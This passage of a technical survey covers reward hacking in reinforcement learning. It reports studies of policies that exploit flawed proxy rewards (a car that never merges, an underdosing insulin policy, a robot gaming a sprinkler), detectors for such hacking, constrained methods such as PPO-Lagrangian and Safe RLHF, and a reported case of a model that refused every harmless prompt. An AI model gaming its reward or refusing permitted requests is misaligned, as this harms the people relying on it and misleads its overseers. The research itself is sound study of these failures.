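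Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward also includes political cost. The larger policy imposes strict rules while hospitals still have few patients, and Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest. Whether the result is harmful therefore depends on whether the true reward includes political cost and how much weight it gives it. A government that expected the public to accept early restrictions might prefer the larger policy.

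In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the weights are 10 for infections, 0.1 for the level of restrictions and 0.01 for abrupt changes in that level. The true reward adds political cost, with a weight of 10 that somebody had to choose. These terms may be on different scales, so equal weights need not mean equal importance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a clearer failure in the same simulator. Their proxy also omits political cost, but the policy trained on it keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. That policy would be hard to defend on economic grounds as well. The proxy's small weight on restrictions may explain why it doesn't penalize the policy enough to prevent this.

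### Larger networks, finer control and better information

The merging and epidemic cases both compare small networks with large ones. Pan and colleagues changed the size of the policy network and the critic together, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward to fall. They then tested three other ways of making a policy more capable.

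| Change | Task and algorithm | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Riverraid, IMPALA | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic, PPO | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| More testing for infection | Epidemic, PPO | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

In the traffic task, each of the car's accelerations was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, and a smaller number gave the policy finer control. In the epidemic task, a higher rate of random testing gave the policy a better picture of the outbreak.

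In both of these PPO tests, the true reward fell while the proxy reward barely changed. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen no sign of trouble, not even the suspiciously high scores that usually come with overoptimisation. The nearly unchanged proxy reward also makes the tests weaker evidence about capability, because finer control and better information didn't help the policies earn more of the reward they trained on.

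The Riverraid result seems to conflict with the table of nine proxies. The proxy in this test gave too little weight to smooth movement, an error that the table lists as harmless. The results probably differ because the table records the effect of larger networks, and longer training exposed a problem that larger networks did not.

### Abrupt shifts

Pan and colleagues call an abrupt fall in true reward a *phase transition*. Policies behave acceptably up to some network size, but slightly larger networks produce quite different behavior, such as stopping cars on the ramp. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not predict the change.

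The merging task suggests a reason for the abruptness. Average speed is high if the car merges smoothly and higher still if it never merges, but a car that hesitates and then merges slowly holds up the other cars. A policy is therefore likely to learn either to merge smoothly or not to merge at all. It is less clear why only the larger networks learned not to merge.

These shifts appear between separately trained policies of different sizes. They don't show that the true reward drops suddenly during a single training run, when a developer might want to stop training. The number of policies is also modest. To test automatic detection, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic and dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 23 policies for the speed proxy in the merging task and 13 for the epidemic task.

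The detection test gives a developer one trusted policy that people have checked. For the merging task with the speed proxy, the trusted policy was a network with one hidden layer of four units. The detector runs an unknown policy, compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same states, and flags large differences.

Pan and colleagues measured how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. A detector that used the average difference did so 89 per cent of the time on the narrowing highway but only 45 per cent on the epidemic. One that used the range of differences managed 88 per cent on the epidemic but 57 per cent on the merging task whose reward had the wrong scope. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and a developer without labelled examples wouldn't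 know which to use.

### Correlated rewards can still come apart

These failures are more worrying because most of the proxy rewards correlated well with the true rewards. Pan and colleagues ran two policies 30 times each, one from the first 1 per cent of training and the other with the highest proxy reward, and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive for the early policy, and lower but still high for the trained one. Only the speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation, and it also led to the most reward hacking.

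Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the rewards based on speed and commute time in the same task. They measured it step by step while a policy that imitated human drivers controlled the automated cars, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of policies they had trained. The correlation therefore depends on how the cars behave and on whether it is measured across steps or whole runs.

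A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards across runs of a single policy shows only that runs scoring well on one reward tend to score well on the other. A different policy can still raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward in every run.

### How much true reward PPO can lose

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the proxy rewards for all three tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds for policies trained without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. All the scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

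| Task | Base policy | PPO on the proxy | Training on the true reward | Loss relative to possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | 41 times |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 times |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | 18 times |

The last column, calculated from the others, compares the loss from training on the proxy with the possible gain from training on the true reward. In traffic, for example, the loss was 55,100 and the possible gain was 1,350. The ratio depends partly on how long each simulation runs, because a blocked car adds to the total commute time until the end. The epidemic results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.86.

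Laidlaw and colleagues first trained all three policies to imitate sensible behaviour. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the epidemic policy imitated a mixture of real and hand-designed government strategies, and the insulin policy imitated an established insulin controller. PPO then moved the policies away from this behaviour. Like the delivery robot that squeezes past, the car that stops on the ramp began with a base policy that hardly ever takes the overrated action.

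Starting training from a good policy can sometimes be enough to prevent reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered to the robot, and the proxy reward is based on how the tomatoes look. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw no reward hacking when training started from their reference policy, so they started from random parameters instead.

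The losses in the table are best read as the damage PPO can do once it finds the flaw in the reward. They don't show how often PPO fails on such tasks, because both studies were set up so that reward hacking would occur. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test ways of preventing it, so they tuned the settings to make it occur when no penalty was applied. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training but made sure that the proxies still led to reward hacking. They trained their insulin policies for 1.5 million steps instead of 50 million, so the failure there doesn't require extremely long training.

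### Insulin with the roles reversed

The later papers swap the proxy and the true reward, so the insulin results in that table do not replicate those of Pan and colleagues. Pan and colleagues trained policies on health risk and found that larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the larger network's treatment more expensive overall. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so the larger network must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented. A patient with good insurance would probably still consider this treatment better.

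Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the PPO policy sacrifices the patient's health to save money when cost is the proxy reward. The proxy includes the cost of hospital visits as well as insulin, so it penalises some of the harm, but evidently not enough. A fall in true reward here means a sicker patient, which is much easier to recognise as harm than a higher bill.

Small changes in dose can cause harm. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are close to the base policy's, only slightly lower on average, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The policy chooses a dose every five minutes, and a full run has 5,760 steps, or 20 days, so a slight shortage has time to build up. The two policies choose similar doses in each state but have very different occupancy measures. Checking a sample of individual doses could easily miss the harm.

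### From written proxies to learned ones

The main evidence on these tasks comes from simulations with hand-written proxy rewards. Simulated drivers will wait behind a stopped car forever. Real drivers would complain or find a way round, and somebody would soon notice the problem. An insulin policy that slightly underdoses a real patient could be harder to catch. The size of a loss in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the same error would do in practice.

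Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence about learned rewards on the same tasks. As a baseline for their method of repairing written proxy rewards, they trained reward models from scratch on comparisons between trajectories, then used PPO to train policies with those models. A program, rather than people, chose the better trajectory in each comparison using the true reward, with some randomness to imitate human inconsistency.

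In the traffic, epidemic and tomato tasks, the baselines' performance tended to oscillate or decline as comparisons accumulated, because a small change in the learned reward could greatly change the policy. A developer without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop collecting comparisons.

In the tomato task, the robot earns the true reward only the first time it visits each tomato. After training on about 1,800 comparisons, in many of which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes, the reward model had instead learned to reward every step on a tomato square. PPO then trained the robot to stay on a single tomato. In a run of 100 steps, the robot could earn the learned reward almost 100 times and the true reward once.

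## Keeping safety as a separate learned cost

The rewards in those simulators combine every goal into one score, so a policy can make up for harm with enough speed or savings. A designer can instead measure safety separately from the reward, with a signal called the *cost* that counts unsafe events such as collisions or harmful answers. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

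### A limit instead of a penalty

Let $C$ be the cost function and $d$ the limit. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, C) \le d$$

An accurate cost can prevent most of the harm caused by a wrong reward. Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it squeezes past a pedestrian, and its average cost is limited to 0.01 per encounter. With the faulty reward model from earlier and no limit, PPO moves towards always squeezing past, for a true reward of −2. With the limit, the policy with the highest modelled reward squeezes past in 1 per cent of encounters and gives way in the rest, for an average true reward of 0.97.

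The designer could also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. The learned reward for squeezing past is 0.7 higher than for giving way, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.7 for giving way to score higher. But the designer doesn't know this difference, and it may change with each retraining of the reward model. A limit of one event in a hundred encounters is easier to choose because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

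### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

The standard way to enforce the limit is to make the penalty adjustable:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; J(\pi, R) - \lambda\,\big(J(\pi, C) - d\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and it changes during training. *PPO-Lagrangian*, a common baseline since 2019, applies this idea to PPO with a second critic that predicts future cost:

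```
repeat until training ends:
    run the policy and record rewards and costs
    λ   ← max(0, λ + α·(average episode cost − d))
    A_R ← advantage estimated with the reward critic
    A_C ← advantage estimated with the cost critic
    A   ← (A_R − λ·A_C) / (1 + λ)
    take PPO's clipped gradient steps using A
    update both critics
```

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the updates from growing as $\lambda$ rises.

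At the start of training, the robot squeezes past in 2 per cent of encounters. That action has a reward advantage of 0.80 and a cost advantage of $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined advantage is 0.21, so PPO still makes the action more probable. With $\lambda = 2$, it is −0.39, so PPO makes the action less probable. The multiplier rises while the robot squeezes past too often, so the combined advantage eventually becomes negative without anyone choosing the penalty by hand.

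### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier depends on the sum of all past violations, so it responds late. In the made-up example below, the limit is 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The average cost rises by 5 per round with no penalty, stays level at $\lambda = 1$, and falls by 5 per round at $\lambda = 2$.

| Round | Average cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 1.33 |
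| 7 | 23.0 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 12.4 | 0 |
| 18 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 22 | 40.6 | 0.70 |

The cost first drops below the limit at round 7, when the multiplier is at its highest. The policy then becomes far more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier has fallen to zero by the time the cost rises again, so the policy goes back over the limit. Whether the final policy is safe can therefore depend on the round in which training stops.

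One remedy, CPPO-PID, uses a method from control engineering. Its multiplier also responds to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, so it adjusts sooner.

Other methods don't use a multiplier. P3O adds a fixed penalty to PPO's objective, but only on cost above the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that for convex problems such a penalty gives the same solution as the constraint if its weight is larger than the best multiplier. Problems with neural-network policies aren't convex, so the proof is only a guide for them. Their own method, C3PO, starts penalising before the policy reaches the limit. With their setting of 5 per cent, it penalises any update predicted to raise the cost by more than 5 per cent of the gap between the current cost and the limit. If the cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the allowed increase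 is 0.5, and it shrinks as the cost gets closer to the limit.

### Reward and cost in Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. In its running tasks, the robot incurs a cost on every step above a speed limit. In its navigation tasks, it incurs costs for events such as entering a hazardous area. Milosevic and colleagues compared eight algorithms on four tasks of each kind. They trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per episode and ran five seeds.

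The comparison also includes P2BPO, a smoother version of P3O's penalty, and two methods based on TRPO. CPO adds the cost limit to TRPO's limit on KL divergence, and C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies within the cost limit. Each table cell gives the final reward and then the cost.

| Algorithm | Ant | Hopper | Car pressing buttons | Point reaching goals | Tasks within the limit, out of 8 |
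|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 5,402 / 887 | 1,810 / 435 | 18.2 / 378 | 26.6 / 50.7 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,210 / 28.9 | 240 / 38.8 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 4 |
| CPPO-PID | 3,205 / 26.2 | 1,657 / 18.6 | −1.2 / 23.8 | 6.1 / 21.8 | 5 |
| P3O | 3,122 / 21.2 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 6 |
| P2BPO | 3,269 / 32.3 | 1,573 / 13.2 | 6.1 / 125 | 25.9 / 39.6 | 3 |
| C3PO | 3,043 / 15.0 | 1,674 / 9.9 | 2.3 / 53.4 | 23.8 / 37.9 | 6 |
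| CPO | 3,106 / 25.1 | 1,696 / 25.7 | 1.1 / 33.5 | 20.4 / 28.2 | 3 |
| C-TRPO | 3,019 / 13.2 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 6 |

Ordinary PPO earned the most reward on seven of the eight tasks, but on the ant task its cost was 35 times the limit. Every constrained method removed nearly all of that cost and kept more than half the reward. On the hopper task, however, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit and earned about a seventh of the reward of the methods that stayed within it. Its results also varied a lot between seeds.

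Milosevic and colleagues argue that oscillating around the limit does not improve the final reward of Lagrangian methods, and that staying within the limit from early in training seems to help. Their table partly supports this. C3PO performed well on most tasks, but with the button-pressing car its cost was more than twice the limit. Only CPPO-PID met the limit there, and its reward was negative. Across the eight tasks, six different algorithms had the highest reward among the methods within the limit, so no method was clearly best.

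In a task where a point-shaped robot pushes a box, C3PO earned a reward of 4.5 at a cost of 20.2, while ordinary PPO earned 0.9 at a cost of 42.9, so a limit on cost doesn't always reduce reward. The experiments used one limit per task. They also used the true cost, supplied by the simulator, so they don't cover errors in a learned cost.

### An average limit is not a limit on every episode

The constraint limits the average cost over episodes. If 95 episodes in a hundred have no cost and the other five have a cost of 500 each, the average is exactly 25 and the policy complies. When costs can't be negative, an average of 25 means that at most 5 per cent of episodes can have a cost of 500 or more, but that is far too many if a cost of 500 means a serious injury.

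Averaging over seeds can also hide runs that exceed the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the humanoid task was 12.7 ± 31.0. If the ± figure is the spread between seeds, at least one seed must have ended well above the limit.

The average cost is more useful if each episode has a cost of 1 when it contains any serious event and 0 otherwise, because the average is then the probability of such an episode. The designer can set the limit at, for example, one in a thousand, though testing it takes thousands of episodes.

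Milosevic and colleagues also distinguish a policy that is safe when training ends from one that is safe throughout training. In a simulator, only the finished policy matters, but a real robot in round 3 of the oscillation example would be hurting people while still in training.

### When the learned cost is wrong

A learned cost can have the same kinds of errors as a learned reward, but the limit makes some of them easier to correct. Suppose the delivery robot can take three routes. The cost is the number of near misses per shift, the limit is 25, and the reward is accurate.

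| Route | Reward | Near misses with pedestrians | Near misses with cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Cycle path | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Side streets | 60 | 12 | 3 |

The next table gives the best policy under different versions of the learned cost.

| Learned cost | Limit | Best policy | True near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25 | Main street on 40% of shifts, side streets on 60% | 25 |
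| Reads 70% of the true cost | 25 | Main street on 83%, side streets on 17% | 35.7 |
| Reads 70% of the true cost | 17.5 | Main street on 40%, side streets on 60% | 25 |
| Misses cyclists | 25 | Main street on 50%, cycle path on 50% | 50 |
| Misses cyclists | 10 | Cycle path on every shift | 60 |

If the learned cost is 70 per cent of the true cost everywhere, a limit of 25 allows $25/0.7 \approx 35.7$ true near misses. The ranking of policies by cost is still correct, so a designer who measures the error on a sample of trusted labels can compensate by lowering the limit to 17.5.

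Lowering the limit can increase near misses if the cost model assigns zero cost to those with cyclists. A robot that always took the main street would have 40 near misses. A limit of 25 raises that to 50, because the robot moves to the cycle path, where most near misses aren't counted. A limit of 10 raises it to 60. The multiplier can't correct this, because multiplying a cost of zero still gives zero. The recorded cost equals the limit in both cases, so it doesn't show the increase.

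A learned cost model is likely to miss hazards when its training data contain few accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots whose operators step in just before a collision. The recording ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A cost model trained on such data may treat the robot's whole approach to the obstacle as harmless.

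PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, prompts a language model to write a somewhat overcautious cost function from a plain description of the danger. The function must flag every step in a set of up to 100 known unsafe ones, and a share of the safe data that is neither too small nor too large. A learned simulator then generates accidents missing from the data. They report fewer violations on a range of Safety Gymnasium tasks. Their training uses fixed data rather than PPO, but the cost function could be used with either. The method still depends on someone having thought of the hazard. If neither the description nor the unsafe examples included cyclists, the function would pass these checks even if it ignored cyclists.

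### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied PPO-Lagrangian to language models. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Agreement between workers was 69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety, compared with 62 per cent when they judged both in a single choice.

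A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with this loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which can't determine where zero lies. The other two terms fix zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. If both answers are unsafe, costs of 2 and 1 give the same first term as costs of −1 and −2, but the other two terms add up to 0.44 for the first pair and 3.44 for the second. Without this fixed zero point, a cost limit of 0 would have no particular meaning.

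Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. Very safe answers can therefore offset a dangerous one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which is within the limit. In the second and third of their three training rounds, they lowered the limit to −3, which makes dangerous answers harder to offset.

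The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the three rounds. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful than the original. Each round's new data and new reward and cost models contributed to these results, so the results don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

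A more direct test compared the first round, which used the adjustable multiplier, with training under seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved performance on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same best policy. A finer search might therefore have closed some of the gap, but the multiplier made that search unnecessary.

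In the third round, the cost model correctly classified 86 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 74 per cent of pairs. The figure of 2.45 per cent comes from human evaluation, so it doesn't depend on the cost model's accuracy. But many of the test prompts covered the same 14 categories as the training labels, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

### Rule-based rewards and over-refusal

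A limit on harmful answers does not prevent *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case at OpenAI. After the team's first PPO run with human safety labels, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set and got a perfect safety score.

They traced the failure to the comparison data. For harmless requests, only a third of the data included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It then scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. A separate cost for harm would not have fixed this, because the helpfulness reward would still have scored refusals too highly. A second cost for needless refusals, with its own limit,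 might have helped.

Mu and colleagues kept a single reward but built its safety part from rules. A language model estimates the probability that simple statements about an answer are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ are those probabilities and combinations of them. The weights $w_i$ are fitted before PPO starts, so that the total reward ranks example answers in the order the rules require. Fitting takes minutes on a laptop, and a developer can change a rule without collecting new comparisons.

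The table gives results for a model of about GPT-4's size. Researchers judged the answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The human labels are a corrected set with more examples of bad refusals.

| Reward used in PPO | Answers with disallowed content | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety labels added | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 2.7% | 3.0% |

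The rules greatly reduced over-refusal but allowed a larger number of harmful answers. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged 4.8 per cent of answers after training with rules and 1.2 per cent after training with human labels. Which method is better depends on how bad the harmful answers are, which these percentages don't measure. The rules also depend heavily on the grader, the model that checks answers against them. The largest grader judged 94 per cent of statements correctly, and the smallest 44 per cent.

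### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later work has kept reward and cost separate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that accept images and still alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces the limit with a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs to address the problem of safe answers compensating for dangerous ones. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without PPO. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights. None of these methods can reveal a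 type of harm that the safety labels never covered.

### A learned filter between the policy and the robot

With penalties and multipliers, a single policy has to learn both the task and safety, and the two goals can pull its updates in opposite directions. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates the goals. PPO trains a task policy on the task reward alone. A second network, the *safety filter*, receives each action the policy proposes and may change it before the robot carries it out.

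The filter relies on a safety critic, which predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then acts as safely as it can. Ordinary cost critics predict the total, so many mild events can count for as much as a severe one. If $Q$ is the predicted harm, with positive values meaning a violation, training the filter minimises

$$\|a_{\text{executed}} - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; Q(s, a_{\text{executed}}) + \delta\big)$$

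where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The filter should leave a safe action alone and change an unsafe one as little as possible. If no action is safe, it should choose one with low predicted harm. The policy trains with the filter in place, so it learns what the robot can achieve after the corrections. When Zhang and colleagues left this out in a Safety Gym driving task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0.

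In that task, every trajectory from the full method was safe, while every other method had some violations. The researchers used three seeds and picked the safest of three late checkpoints from each method, which tends to make the safety figures look better. They also tested a simulated humanoid robot near areas it must not enter.

| Method | Safe while walking | Return while walking | Safe after a push | Return after a push |
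|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Hand-designed filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

While the robot was walking, the learned filter kept it as safe as the hand-designed one did and reduced its return much less. About two of the 4,096 trajectories with the learned filter were unsafe. After a push, the learned filter was barely safer than the hand-designed one, and its return was lower because the robot sometimes fell over to stay out of the protected area.

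Someone still has to choose the filter's penalty weight $\lambda$. In a simple test task, 100 per cent of trajectories were safe at the usual maximum weight and 99.99 per cent at half that weight, but only 0.01 per cent were safe at a quarter of it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect filter would preserve the best safe policy, but state that their learned filter has no formal safety guarantee. Its critic discounts future harm, its penalty is finite, and its networks make errors. They demonstrated the filter on a real humanoid without reporting safety statistics for those tests. The filter responds only to the harm its designers defined, which in the humanoid tasks was entering a protected area, not falling. Because PPO trains through the filter, it may learn to propose actions that the critic wrongly accepts, much as it exploits errors in a reward model.

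## Rewards that encode moral judgements

A position sensor is enough to detect that a robot has entered a protected area, but wrongdoing is harder to detect because it depends so much on context. Researchers have turned moral judgements into numbers in four main ways, and each tends to fail in a different way.

| Source of the number | Example | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on labelled acts | A network scores "I take lamp" for wrongness | A theft in unusual words gets a low score |
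| A cost for breaking ranked norms | Pushing a person costs 200 times as much as the worst breach of the next norm | The ranking is wrong, or a second offence costs nothing |
| A rule from one moral theory | The agent loses 3 points for betraying a partner who cooperated | The rule covers one situation and leaves others open |
| A language model as judge | The agent's stated reasons get a mark from 0 to 4 | Good arguments earn a high mark for a bad act |

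### A classifier of immoral acts

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test built from 25 text adventure games by Infocom. The player types short commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event. They rated the severity of each harmful event from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. The games' own points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points when experts played the games through were immoral.

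The researchers meant these annotations for scoring agents, not for training them. To steer the agents, they used RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements about short scenarios. The model received each possible command as a sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and returned a score $f$ for how immoral the command was.

The learner was not PPO. An existing agent called CALM used one language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to estimate the value $Q(c,a)$ of command $a$ in context $c$. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered that value for commands that scored above a threshold $\tau$:

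$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 effectively bans the command. Another variant subtracted 0.5 from the reward after each flagged command, which is closer to how a moral score would enter PPO. For comparison, an *oracle* version of each method used the annotations instead of the classifier.

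| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| CALM alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Immorality here is the sum of the degrees of all harmful acts towards others. The classifier's ban reduced it by 39 per cent, with lower scores in 22 of the 25 games, and barely affected progress. The paper's text gives 64 per cent and 23 games, which doesn't match its tables. CALM's score is about 64 per cent higher than the score with the ban, which may explain the larger figure.

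With the oracle's perfect information, the ban removed 3.00 points of immorality per episode. With the classifier it removed 1.23, so the classifier's errors accounted for the other 1.77 points, more than half of the original total. With the reward penalty, the errors accounted for only 0.89 points, but 1.26 remained even with the oracle. A penalty of 0.5 is presumably too small to outweigh the reward that some immoral acts earn.

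Missing information explains part of that shortfall. RoBERTa received only the command, so "I take lamp" got the same score whether the lamp belonged to the player or to someone else, while the annotations depend on what happens in the game. RoBERTa also had an accuracy of only 63.4 per cent on a hard set of moral questions from ETHICS.

Without the threshold, the method subtracts ten times the raw score from every command's value. If two harmless commands score 0.02 and 0.10, their values shift by 0.8 relative to each other, which can outweigh what the agent has learned about the game. In the experiment, using raw scores reduced completion to 3.08 per cent and left immorality at 2.42.

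These agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games, so they seldom had to choose between winning and behaving well. The expert playthroughs reached the end with an immorality score of 14.12, although they included few unnecessary wrongs. A more capable agent would therefore probably lose more progress under a ban, and it might also find more of the classifier's mistakes. CALM chose from commands that another model suggested, whereas a language model trained with PPO writes its own text and could learn which descriptions of an attack score below the threshold.

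### Costs for breaking ranked norms

A classifier that only flags wrong acts gives no guidance when every option is wrong. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases with 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a robot has to reach a goal while a trolley heads for five people. If the robot does nothing, all five die. If it pulls a lever, the trolley kills three people on another track. If it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley, only the bystander dies.

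A *norm* in this benchmark requires or forbids some pattern of behaviour, and a *morality chain* ranks several norms. Each norm $i$ gives a policy a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is full compliance. The overall metric is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big)$$

Norm 1 has the highest priority and norm $k$ the lowest. The constant $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With $\beta = 0.01$, two norms get weights of 200 and 1, and three get 20200, 200 and 1. An improvement of 0.01 on a higher norm then outweighs any possible loss on all the lower ones.

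The ranking determines which action is best. The table shows the formula applied to the robot's three options, with one norm against causing harm by pushing and another against deaths.

| Action | Deaths | Metric if avoiding the push comes first | Metric if avoiding deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

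Under the first ranking, letting five people die scores 0.995, so a robot can average close to 1 and still do poorly on the lower norm. This ranking can also be hard to train on. If a designer rescales the cost to run from 0 to 1, pulling the lever lowers it by only 0.002 compared with doing nothing. The robot loses 1 point of reward for every step, so if reaching the lever takes one extra step, the cost must be weighted about 500 times as heavily as the reward before the detour is worthwhile.

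The cost signal also counts a violation of a norm against an action, such as pushing, only once per episode. After a robot has pushed one person, that norm no longer discourages it from pushing a second. A separate norm that counts the people harmed would still apply.

Rosen and colleagues trained robots with four algorithms and compared the results with random actions. Plain PPO used only the task reward, which was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 if the robot came to harm and −1 per step. Shaped PPO subtracted a fixed multiple of the moral cost from that reward. PPO-Lagrangian adjusted the multiple during training, and CPO limited the cost within a trust region. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the scenarios for each ranking.

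| Ranking of norms | Scenarios | Plain PPO | Shaped PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 6 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Fewest harmed, plus the robot's own safety | 2 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| No direct harm, then fewest harmed | 3 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No direct harm, then fewest harmed, plus the robot's own safety | 3 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

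Shaped PPO had the best score in all 14 cases, and plain PPO did worse than random actions in 12 of them. Plain PPO's reward included the robot's own safety but nobody else's, and the robot learned to protect itself while people died. In a scenario where the robot can sacrifice itself, plain PPO scored 0.192 and random actions scored 0.955.

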